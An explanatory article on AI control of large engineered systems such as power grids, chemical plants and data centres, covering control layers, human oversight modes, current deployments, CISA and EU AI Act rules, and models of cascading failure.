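# AI control of large engineered systems: robustness, containment of failures and the human failsafe

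## What does it mean for an AI to run a large engineered system?

Large engineered systems that people depend on, such as power grids, water networks, chemical plants, railways and cloud platforms, contain thousands of machines that have to work together, often over a wide area. Nobody could adjust all those machines by hand, so controllers make most of the adjustments. A controller is a device or program that reads measurements of a system and decides what the system does next. For most of the history of these systems, controllers were mechanical regulators, electrical relays or programs with fixed rules. An AI runs such a system, in whole or (far more often) in part, when a learned model makes or shapes some of those decisions.

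The word "learned" matters because people use "AI" loosely. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner bodies, covers operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment. It defines AI broadly enough to include the fixed if-then routines of factory controllers, but concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents because they raise the harder safety questions. The narrower sense is the useful one, since simple devices such as thermostats need no new theory of safety.

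### The feedback loop

A regional power grid is a good example because a single number, the frequency of its alternating current, shows whether supply matches demand. All the conventional generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, which in North America should be 60 cycles a second (60 hertz). The frequency rises when supply exceeds demand and drops when supply falls short. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the corporation that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, compares frequency to the water level in a utility's storage tanks, which the pumps must hold steady while customers draw water.

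A control system holds a quantity such as a level steady by repeating a loop. A sensor measures the quantity. The controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and works out a correction, which an actuator such as a valve, motor or switch carries out. Then the sensor measures again. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this a closed loop in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology. The governor on a turbine is a very simple closed loop. When the turbine slows, the governor lets in more steam to speed it up. In manual mode, people do everything. In an open loop, the equipment follows its settings regardless of the result, like a garden sprinkler on a timer.

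A control room runs the same loop for a whole region, with a little more arithmetic. A region that trades power with its neighbours has to get two things right, the flow across its borders and the frequency, and operators combine them in one figure, the area control error (ACE). Without some small corrections, such as the one for faulty meters, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

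B stands for the region's share of the duty to support the frequency, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. In a worked example from NERC, a region with B = −50 has agreed to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310, while the frequency is 60.01 hertz. Imports count as negative outflow, so the first term is −10. The second term is 10 × (−50) × 0.01 = −5, and subtracting it leaves an ACE of −5 megawatts. The region should therefore generate 5 megawatts more, even though the frequency is already slightly high. An operator who looked only at frequency would reduce generation instead. Software recalculates ACE at least every six seconds, and a program called automatic generation control signals power stations to raise or lower their output.

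### The layers of control, and how fast each must act

Suppose a large power station suddenly drops off the grid. Before any controller acts, the spinning mass of the remaining generators releases some of its energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Then governors all over the grid add power. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) classes governors as "primary control" because they respond to local conditions without instructions. In one event on the grid of the western United States and Canada, the frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss. Governors stop the fall, but they do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. Supervisory control, the layer that sets targets for many local controllers, does that. Here it consists of automatic generation control and the dispatchers who work beside it. Finally, the dispatchers line up fresh reserves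 for the next loss.

Protection equipment is separate from all this. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line or transformer and, at signs of a short circuit, opens the circuit breakers that isolate it. GE Vernova's *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying*, a classic text, describes a grid with a separate zone of protection around each element, so that a fault normally opens only the breakers of its own zone. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* describes a relay on a 345-kilovolt line in New Mexico that operated 1.56 milliseconds into a fault. The fault was cleared after about 24 milliseconds, nearly all of which the breaker took to open. The relay's manufacturer supplied that case, which shows good equipment performing well; a tenth of a second is more typical. Other relays monitor the frequency of the whole grid and, if it falls to a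 preset value, disconnect blocks of customers within seconds or less to keep everyone else supplied.

The table shows the layers. The times for the control layers come from NERC, and most of the AI uses come from CISA's list for the layers of an industrial plant, which match these only roughly.

| Layer | In a power grid | Time it has to act | What an AI could do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Meters, valves, switches | Continuous | Nothing itself; the devices supply data for training models |
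| Protection | Relays and circuit breakers | Milliseconds to tenths of a second | Little at present; fixed logic does the job |
| Local controllers | Turbine governors | Milliseconds to about a minute | Run a small model that detects anomalies, balances load or holds a known safe state |
| Supervisory control | Automatic generation control, dispatchers | 1 to 10 minutes, on readings 2 to 6 seconds apart | Give early warning of equipment faults, recommend actions, adjust targets |
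| Scheduling of reserves | Dispatchers and planners | 10 minutes to hours | Forecast demand and supply |
| Business networks | Maintenance planning, office systems | Hours to days | Use language models and agents on data exported from the plant |

Some AI systems are too slow for some control tasks. CISA cautions that AI systems may miss the strict timing of industrial control, and that running a model in a distant data centre adds transmission delay. In the grid example, a language model that took twenty seconds to answer would respond ten seconds after the grid frequency had reached its lowest point. The same model would have ample time to help plan the next day's reserves.

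The slow layers can also cause harm. NIST describes nested loops, where the set point of one loop depends on the result of another. An AI in the control room can therefore cause trouble without operating any valve itself. If it sends every power station a target that is five per cent too low, the local controllers will accurately hold their machines to the wrong target.

### Kinds of AI controller

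Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. Engineers build a simulator of the grid and let a program try actions in it, such as opening a line or shifting output from one station to another. The simulator returns a score, high if every line stays within its limits and low if one overloads, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. After many rounds, the result is a policy, a function from measurements to actions. It can run in a fraction of a second because the slow work was done in training. However, a policy that works in the simulator may fail on the real grid. Large networks are also difficult because they have so many possible configurations. A network with 50 switches, each open or closed, has 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, a paper by Mussi, Metelli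 and colleagues, who include researchers and operators of grids, railways and air traffic, lists this difficulty among the main limits of the method.

A forecasting model makes predictions and issues no commands. It might predict the next day's demand D from the weather and past consumption, then pass the figure to an optimiser, a conventional program that picks the cheapest outputs g₁, g₂, … gₙ for the n power stations such that g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ = D and no line exceeds its limit. Only the prediction of D is learned, and engineers can inspect every step after it. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, gives better forecasts a prominent place, alongside real-time recommendations to staff. If D is 500 megawatts too low, even an optimiser that works perfectly will schedule 500 megawatts too little generation.

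A language-model agent receives a goal and some material (alarms, a procedure, a maintenance log) as text and writes out a next step. Ordinary software turns that step into a call to a tool, which might query a database, run a simulation or change a set point. The tool's output goes back to the model as text, and the cycle repeats. The damage such an agent can do depends on which tools its owner has connected. It can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, which neither of the other two designs does well, but it is less predictable. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same alarm may lead to different actions, and the model may state plausible falsehoods. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

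The three designs can also work together. An agent might read the operator's request, call the forecasting model and pass the result to the optimiser.

### How much the AI may do alone

An AI that advises leaves the action to a person. Grid engineers now test remedies by hand in simulators and rely heavily on experience. Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant that would recommend remedies for overloaded lines and learn from the operators' responses. Such advice has a deadline, because an overloaded line heats up and expands until automatic equipment disconnects it. The "last time to decide" is the moment of disconnection minus the time the remedy takes to work. If the line will be disconnected in twenty minutes and a power station needs fifteen to raise its output, the operator has five minutes to receive the advice, judge it and act.

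An AI that acts within fixed limits can take small actions without permission. For instance, it may change a station's power target by up to 20 megawatts but need a dispatcher's approval for any larger change. The limit works only if it is enforced outside the model, in code or hardware that the model cannot alter.

An AI may also send its decisions straight to the equipment, without routine human approval. The railway operators in the study by Mussi and colleagues are exploring an arrangement close to this, in which the AI would detect a delay, decide on a new schedule and execute it. Supervisors would review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains get priority, but would no longer make real-time decisions about individual trains.

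Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, classify AI control by the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, the AI cannot proceed until someone approves. With a human *on* the loop, the AI proceeds unless someone interrupts it, so an action goes ahead if the person does nothing. With a human *in command*, people set the goals and limits and leave the rest to the machine. The human is *out* of the loop when the system runs without routine intervention. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow this for routine operation and for tasks such as load balancing within milliseconds, but only with preset safety constraints and a fallback.

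How much autonomy an AI needs depends partly on the layer it controls. A person cannot approve an action that must finish within 25 milliseconds, so the only alternative to an AI at the protection layer is another automatic device. GE Vernova's text says of relays that "it is unwise to rely on an operator" where protection has to be quick and accurate. It adds, however, that a skilled operator can do better than a relay when trouble develops slowly, and can keep a valuable machine in service that the relay would have cut off. Human approval is possible in layers where there are minutes or hours to act. CISA recommends it for AI that actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

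### Robustness, safe states and failure

Robustness is the ability to keep working within limits despite faults, errors and conditions the designers did not expect. Grid operators test part of this with a standard rule, the N−1 condition, which requires that when any one element is out of service, the others stay within their limits. The test covers only listed faults, which are easier to handle than unexpected conditions. Resilience is broader and includes the capacity to absorb a shock, recover and adapt. A grid that fails once in thirty years but takes two weeks to restart is robust but not very resilient.

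Redundancy can make a system more robust by adding a second component that can do the job of the first, but it works only if the two do not fail together. Where possible, utilities therefore put back-up relays in a different station from the relays they back up, with no shared equipment. According to GE Vernova's text, some utilities run both sets from one battery to save money. A second copy of the same AI model provides doubtful redundancy, because whatever misleads one copy is likely to mislead the other.

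A safe state is a condition the system can be put into and left in without harm. A lift can reach one without power because springs close its brake unless an electric current holds it open. If the power fails, the car stops and the passengers can wait there safely for an engineer. An aircraft has no safe state in the air. Air moving over its wings holds it up, and it would keep moving even if every controller on board stopped working. It can glide without its engines, but it still needs steering. Its safe state is on the ground, and a person or a machine has to fly it there.

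Designers therefore make some systems fail-safe and others fail-operational. A fail-safe design, like the lift's brake, moves to the safe state by itself when something breaks. A fail-operational design keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well, because stopping would itself cause an accident. NIST recommends a similar approach for operational technology, called graceful degradation, in which the system moves from full automation to emergency operation, with operators more involved, and then to manual operation.

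Parts of the power grid have a safe state, but the grid as a whole has hardly any. A single line is safe when disconnected, and protective relays disconnect it many times a year. The current it carried then moves to other lines, which can strain the rest of the grid. Shutting down the whole grid harms the hospitals, water pumps and refineries that depend on it, even if no grid equipment is damaged. If an AI performs the supervisory control and someone switches it off, the governors keep working and the lights stay on. But governors cannot restore the frequency, their spare capacity is finite, and demand keeps changing, so another controller must take over within minutes.

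Any AI that runs part of such a system raises three questions. The first is how to keep the controller within its limits when its designers cannot foresee every condition it will meet. One group of methods, called runtime assurance, uses a simpler mechanism to check each action and replace the dangerous ones. The second question is how to stop a failure from spreading when cutting off the faulty part puts more load on its neighbours. The third is who or what takes over if the system cannot simply stop, and whether they can do it in the time left.

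## What do AI systems control today, and what do the rules allow?

AI systems already move valves in a few chemical and gas plants without human approval for each move. In power grid control rooms, they mostly forecast and advise. Much of the public evidence about the plants comes from the companies that built or bought the controllers, so the savings they report warrant some caution. The rules are largely voluntary, and the EU's binding law does not yet apply to these systems.

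### Process plants

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company, uses a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant to separate butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. If the column's liquid level fluctuates, product quality suffers, and heavy use of steam wastes energy and money. The plant had tried and failed to automate the two most important valves, so operators adjusted them by hand, according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study by Yokogawa, the firm that supplied the AI.

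Most automatic loops in such plants use PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). If e is the gap between the set point and the measurement, the controller computes:

correction = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of e over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

The first term responds to the present error, the second to an error that has persisted and the third to one that is growing or shrinking. Engineers choose the constant for each term. The method suits a loop in which one valve controls one measurement. At Yokkaichi, two valves had to be balanced against each other while the weather kept disturbing the process, and even the plant's more elaborate control software could not do this.

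Yokogawa's replacement is a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP, which it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The two companies introduced it in three steps. First, they trained the algorithm on a simulator of the plant. Then the AI calculated valve settings and the operators typed them into the plant's control system, so a person saw every setting before it took effect. Finally, the AI operated the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022. A revised version took over that April, after a maintenance shutdown, and the plant still uses the system routinely.

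Yokogawa, which sells the controller, reports that the plant now uses 40 per cent less steam. It gives no baseline, though manual operation seems most likely. The AI keeps the level within about 5 per cent of its target, and the staff hope to reach 2 per cent.

In interviews, the staff said they had no worries about the AI because the plant has safety instrumentation (separate equipment that acts when a process passes a dangerous limit) and because they could stop the AI and go back to normal operation. Yet during the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to stop it. The AI was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of, and they were unsure when they should step in. If they stopped the AI, people would have to control the two valves, because ordinary automation had never managed to.

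A larger deployment followed at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports that Yokogawa announced it on 29 October 2025. The AI runs acid gas removal. Raw natural gas can contain hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, which the plant washes out with a liquid called an amine. The plant then heats the amine with steam to reuse it. Too little amine or steam leaves acid gas in the product, and too much wastes energy.

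Several coordinated FKDPP programs control the process. The companies call them agents, but they are reinforcement-learning controllers, not language models. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering, they were introduced in three phases, each of which optimised further sections until the AI controlled the core of the unit. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and checked their reliability before connecting them to its existing control system at the plant, whose safety functions stayed in use.

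The companies claim that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and electricity use by about 5 per cent. They also claim far fewer manual interventions, but give no figure. They called these results initial and said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

Keeping the old safety functions is sensible, but they catch only some mistakes. A safety system that acts when pressure becomes dangerous will not react if an AI wastes steam for a month at a safe pressure. Somebody has to look for such errors in the plant's ordinary records.

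### Data centres

Google gave an AI direct control of cooling earlier than either plant did. From 2016 its data centres used a system that recommended settings to the staff. Its 2018 post *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* described a successor that acted by itself. Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those within the safety limits.

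Google added several safeguards to its AI control of data centre cooling. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against a list of limits written by the data centre's operators, and the local control system checked them again when it received them. Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to fixed rules. Google also kept the AI within narrower limits than the equipment required, which gave up some of the possible savings. Google reported average savings of about 30 per cent.

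Google and DeepMind, its AI subsidiary, later tried the approach in buildings that Google did not run. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two sites. Those figures also come from the developers. They are well below the 2018 figure, but the comparison is weak because the buildings and their existing controls were different.

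Cooling and distillation both suit this kind of AI because the quantities being controlled usually change over minutes, engineers can build a reasonably accurate simulator, and there is already another way to run the equipment. They leave much more room for error than a transmission grid does.

### Power grids

ERCOT manages about 90 per cent of the electricity demand in Texas, for more than 27 million customers. In August 2025 it listed two learned forecasting tools in use. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Each looks two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Seven models make separate predictions and the tool averages them:

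forecast = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇) / 7

Averaging the seven models' forecasts reduces errors that point in different directions, but does little about an error they all share, for example because none of them was trained on weather like today's. In some extreme weather, ERCOT produces an additional forecast with an eighth model, a neural network designed for sequences.

ERCOT was also developing an AI tool to find errors in its electricity market, where most abnormal prices came from wrong data going into the program that dispatches power stations. Existing checks use fixed rules, and some errors could remain hidden for more than six months. The AI tool would check the inputs to this conventional program but would not give orders to power stations.

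In the next step ERCOT envisages, AI would still only give advice. In an emergency, a language model might gather readings from across the grid and recommend, for example, that operators disconnect some customers. ERCOT notes that such models lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles, and it wants experts to oversee them. It says its progress with AI in general has been slow because people find it hard to see how the models reach their results, much of its data is incomplete or scattered, and few of its staff have experience with machine learning.

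People still make the decisions partly for legal reasons. NERC's binding standard on operators' credentials, PER-003, requires grid operators to staff their real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. The standard allows automatic action, and automatic generation control already adjusts power stations every few seconds. But a company that replaced its dispatchers with an AI would violate the standard.

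Accountability is another obstacle. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results and a lack of audit trails hold back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Investigators would need this information after a blackout. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the company that runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, says that AI has enormous potential but that it will not be realised overnight.

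The American projects announced in 2026 mostly aim to help operators and planners. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes several grid projects among the 278 that the US Department of Energy announced that July. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who leads some of the work, said that operators examine only a handful of billions of possible situations. His models learn from voltages, power flows and frequency, and he claims that they can complete studies for connecting a data centre in minutes, instead of the months or years these now take. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the same problem of connecting new users. A mistake in such a study could lead to a badly planned grid, but engineers would have time to find it.

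Another project comes closer to live operation. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes how Pacific Northwest National Laboratory will test AI from Amazon Web Services in its own control centre. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of grid physics, which is meant to reduce the false statements that language models produce. They could help operators choose where to shut off power during a wildfire, for example, but the operators would still make the decision.

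AI directly controls some electricity use on the customers' side of the meter. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes programs that adjust the heating and cooling of commercial buildings, and others that move tasks such as laundry to cheaper hours. In RAND's simulation of a bitterly cold week in Europe, the heating and cooling programs more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. Moving tasks to other hours improved reserves but had little effect on prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. These results are simulated, but the programs have started to come into use, and grid dispatchers do not direct each of their actions.

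RAND also reports that operators have begun to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault means opening switches, so the AI has direct control wherever no person confirms the action.

In thousands of separate simulations, RAND's researchers gave AI to more and more of the operators on one grid, and the whole grid's performance began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to the unexpected moves. The result depends on how the simulation represents operators who lack AI, and no one has yet reproduced it on a real grid. Still, utilities will not all adopt AI at the same time, so the industry should expect mixed grids for some years.

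### Transport and water

In other sectors, an "autonomous system" often means a robot that looks after infrastructure but doesn't run it. Sharma and Pursiainen list drones that inspect transmission towers, crawling robots that examine pipes and dams, and underwater vehicles that check cables. When an AI steers a crawler through a water main, the usual controllers still run the pumps and valves. If the AI fails, the utility may lose a robot or miss a crack.

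In autonomous cars and ships, by contrast, the AI controls a machine that can kill people, but it controls only one vehicle at a time. An AI that rescheduled every train on a railway would have a much wider reach, and the railway operators mentioned earlier are still exploring that idea.

### The guidance of December 2025

CISA and its eight partners published the fullest official advice on AI in operational technology in December 2025. The agencies want owners first to understand the risks of AI and train their staff, and then to ask whether they need AI, since an established technology may do the job without the added complexity. Owners who go ahead should test the AI on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in production.

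The agencies' main recommendation on control is to limit, rather than ban, active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where an AI changes control logic while the plant runs, they suggest points at which a person must step in, triggered for instance by a safety threshold or a second sensor. They also advise owners to send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection back in. This works for an AI that only advises, but one that operates a valve needs a path for its commands, which the owner has to secure.

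Every process that uses AI should have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should set thresholds for doing so, such as a minimum level of performance or safety. The agencies give no numbers, because these depend on the plant, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a tank's safety system shuts the process down when the level is 15 per cent above target. The level can rise by at most 1 percentage point a minute, and an operator needs 6 minutes to take over and stop the rise. The AI must then hand over at or below:

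15 − (1 × 6) = 9 per cent above target

With a seemingly cautious threshold of 12 per cent, the shutdown could still come before the operator had control. An automatic fallback controller that took over in half a minute would allow a threshold as high as 14.5 per cent. How much freedom the AI can have therefore depends on how quickly the fallback can take over.

CISA and its partners also address AI built into purchased equipment. Some industrial devices now include it, so an owner could acquire AI without planning to, and some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. The agencies recommend contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features and let the operator switch them off. They also want logs that record the AI's decisions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Such logs would help fill the gap in utilities' records that Wilden's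 expert described.

The guidance is voluntary, and none of the nine agencies is from Japan or Saudi Arabia, where the two process plants are. Both plants kept a way to return to conventional or manual control, as the agencies advise, but they also let the AI act without human approval of each move, which the agencies would limit. Yokkaichi had been running that way for more than three years when the guidance appeared.

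### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties and treats an AI system as "high-risk" if it is a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen explain a safety component as one whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the infrastructure. Which systems count depends on how regulators apply that definition. An AI that could overpressurise a gas network would presumably qualify, but a demand forecaster whose mistakes a dispatcher can correct might not. Chemical plants are not on the list, so the Act would cover a controller like the one in Yokkaichi only by some other route, if at all.

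Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for the risk of trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. If the AI balances a grid, another controller must be ready to take over, which is harder to provide than a button.

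Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It leaves the method open, so the Act does not strictly require a fallback controller. Functional-safety standards, which set out how to show that safety equipment works, are more detailed.

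As Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Its measures may include built-in limits that the AI cannot override, and overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. However, no statute can guarantee that a trained person with authority will be able to step in on time.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

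### North American grid rules

NERC can make binding reliability standards, but its November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations is not one of them. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes voluntary NERC guidance from May 2026 on data centres and other very large customers, whose demand can drop suddenly or swing up and down. This guidance concerns AI only as a consumer of electricity.

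The binding rules that affect AI in American control rooms are therefore mostly older ones written for other purposes, such as PER-003 and NERC's cybersecurity standards. The cybersecurity standards make it hard to run critical grid software in a commercial cloud, where companies in other industries often run their models. ERCOT suggests that NERC may need to revise the definitions in those standards. Until then, a grid operator that wants a large model may have to buy the computers to run it. State authorities have also begun to examine the use of AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York audited its utilities' use of AI and found a risk in their "growing dependency".

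### Matching the human's role to the task

Sharma and Pursiainen try to specify what general laws leave open by assigning each of their four modes of oversight to particular tasks, according to the harm an error could do, the time available and the strengths of people and machines.

| Human's role | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | Nearest real or proposed case |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Routine operation; balancing within milliseconds | Protective relays, which use fixed logic and no AI |
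| On the loop | Steady operation; predictive maintenance | The AI controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili |
| In the loop | Restoring service; reconfiguring a network | The Yokkaichi trial in which operators typed in the AI's settings |
| In command | Crises and recovery from disasters | The proposed railway scheduler, whose supervisors would set priorities |

The last row poses a problem. A person in command does not approve individual actions, so the AI has more freedom from moment to moment than it would with a person in the loop. Yet Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis, when events differ from its training data. They respond that the modes can operate together. During a large blackout, officials might decide that hospitals come before factories, while engineers approve each switching step that the AI proposes. This is reasonable, but the scheme is based on earlier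 literature and standards, not on trials in control rooms.

Switching to closer oversight in an emergency also requires people to change roles. A supervisor who has watched a steady process for months must suddenly start approving actions one by one, under stress and with too much information. Sharma and Pursiainen say both conditions degrade human judgement, and they recommend simulator training and exercises. The switch also slows the controller, because the AI must wait for each approval while lines heat up and the frequency falls.

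## How does one fault bring down a whole system?

Most faults in a large system stay small. In a power grid, a relay isolates the broken line, the neighbouring lines take over its load, and few customers notice. Sometimes the neighbouring lines cannot carry the extra load, and the fault becomes a cascade, a chain in which each failure causes others by overloading parts or sending them false signals. Cascades can happen without AI, but an AI controller that runs a grid or a plant works under the same conditions that produce them.

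### Load redistribution

Suppose three identical power lines run from a power station to a city. Each carries 60 units of power and can carry up to 80. A fault makes one line trip, meaning that its relay disconnects it. The city still draws 180 units, so the other two lines must carry 90 each. Both become overloaded and trip, and the city loses power. Only one line had a fault, but the city lost all three because the relays on the other two correctly protected them from overload.

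A slightly lower load would have prevented this. If n identical lines each carry a load L and have a capacity C, the system survives the loss of one line when:

n × L ÷ (n − 1) ≤ C

With three lines that can each carry 80 units, the load per line, L, can be at most 53.3. At 53 units per line, a trip leaves the other two with 79.5 each, and neither trips. At 54, they would have to carry 81 each, and both would trip. This limit is the N−1 condition for this small grid. It doesn't protect against a second fault, because the last line would then have to carry the whole load.

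In a real grid, power divides among lines according to their electrical properties, so one line may receive most of the extra load when another fails, and a modest overload may take minutes to trip a line. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes how a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line. Generation in one part of the grid then dropped unexpectedly, and a couple of minutes after the line tripped, this drop was causing growing overloads elsewhere. An N−1 test for the loss of that line would not have included the drop in generation that followed.

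### How far a cascade runs

A branching process is a simple model of how far a chain of failures goes. Suppose each failure directly causes r others on average. The first failure causes r more, those cause r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

The total is 2 failures at r = 0.5, 10 at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99. A small loss of margin therefore does far more harm to a system whose r is already close to 1. If r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and a cascade can run through the entire system.

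Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. If the number of further failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual choice for counts of independent events), then at r = 0.9 about 41 per cent of cascades stop at the first failure, but the standard deviation of cascade size is 30, three times the average. Operators could see years of minor disturbances and have little idea how close they were to a major one.

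The model treats r as a constant, but r varies. In the three-line example, one trip causes no others at 53 units and two others at 54. In a real cascade, r may rise as the surviving parts take on more load, or fall when protective equipment splits the grid into sections. The model also assumes that failures cause one another, so it misses common-cause failures, in which a shared flaw disables many parts at once. Nor does it include where or when failures occur, although operators have time to act when ten failures are spread over an hour but not when they happen within ten seconds. The formula is therefore more useful for warning about thin margins than for forecasting a particular blackout.

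### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers and telecommunications, which in turn need electricity. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives an example in which a power station fails and the servers that depend on it stop. Other power stations that depend on those servers then shut down, and the blackout eventually covers more than half the system.

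Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out how much this dependence matters. In their model, which *Nature* published in 2010, each node of one network depends on nodes of another. Take the simplest version, in which the links are random and every node has one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. Let k be the average number of links per node and g the share of nodes in the working cluster. In a single random network, a node belongs to the cluster if at least one of its links leads there, which gives:

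g = 1 − e^(−kg)

In a coupled pair, the node and its partner must both pass this test, so the right-hand side is squared:

g = (1 − e^(−kg))²

With an average of two links per node, a single network keeps about 80 per cent of its nodes connected, but two coupled networks both fall apart. Buldyrev and colleagues found that a coupled pair needs an average of about 2.45 links per node to survive, against 1 for a single network. The pair also fails more abruptly. As a single network loses links, its main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing, but the cluster in a coupled pair still contains about half the nodes just before it disappears.

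Highly connected nodes, or hubs, protect a single network against random failures because most failures hit less important nodes. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that when two networks are coupled, a wider spread in the number of links per node makes the pair more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails.

Real infrastructure is sturdier than this model in some ways. Batteries in control rooms and turbine governors that work without instructions each remove a dependence, at least for a few hours. But running a grid's AI controller in a distant data centre makes it depend on a network connection and on electricity supplied by someone else.

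### Designs tuned to expected faults

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle argued that careful design can create fragility. One of their examples is a forest whose owner wants as much timber as possible but expects fires. The best plan puts firebreaks where sparks usually fall and plants trees densely everywhere else. This plan works very well when sparks fall where expected, but badly if they start to fall somewhere new.

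Suppose a forest has two districts, A and B, and 99 out of 100 fires start in A. The owner can afford 11 kilometres of firebreak. The area each fire burns, in hectares, is 100 divided by the kilometres of firebreak in its district.

| Plan | Fire in A burns | Fire in B burns | Average if 1% of fires start in B | Average if half start in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 km in each district | 18.2 ha | 18.2 ha | 18.2 ha | 18.2 ha |
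| 10 km in A, 1 km in B | 10 ha | 100 ha | 10.9 ha | 55 ha |

The second plan is nearly the best one for the expected fires, but it does worse than the even split once more than about 9 per cent of fires start in B. The owner calculated correctly from a wrong estimate of where fires start, and the more closely the plan fitted that estimate, the more damage the error did.

The same applies to any optimiser that runs a system close to its limits, whether or not it uses AI. If engineers give an optimiser only the limit of 80 units for each of the three lines, it may load all three to 80. If they add the N−1 condition, it will tend to load each line to the new limit of 53.3, because the cheapest solution usually lies at some limit. If hot weather has reduced each line's real capacity to 78, the next trip blacks out the city. A cautious dispatcher might have stayed at 50, but that slack counts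 as waste in the optimiser's score.

Engineers can restore the slack, as Google did when it kept its cooling AI within narrower limits than the equipment required. But somebody has to choose the size of the margin before an unexpected fault occurs and justify its cost in the years when nothing goes wrong.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, however careful the staff are. He made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with little slack, so that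 trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture has little effect on the rest of it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

Perrow doubted the usual remedies, such as extra safety devices, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others. He also saw a conflict in managing such systems, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires a drilled, centrally directed response.

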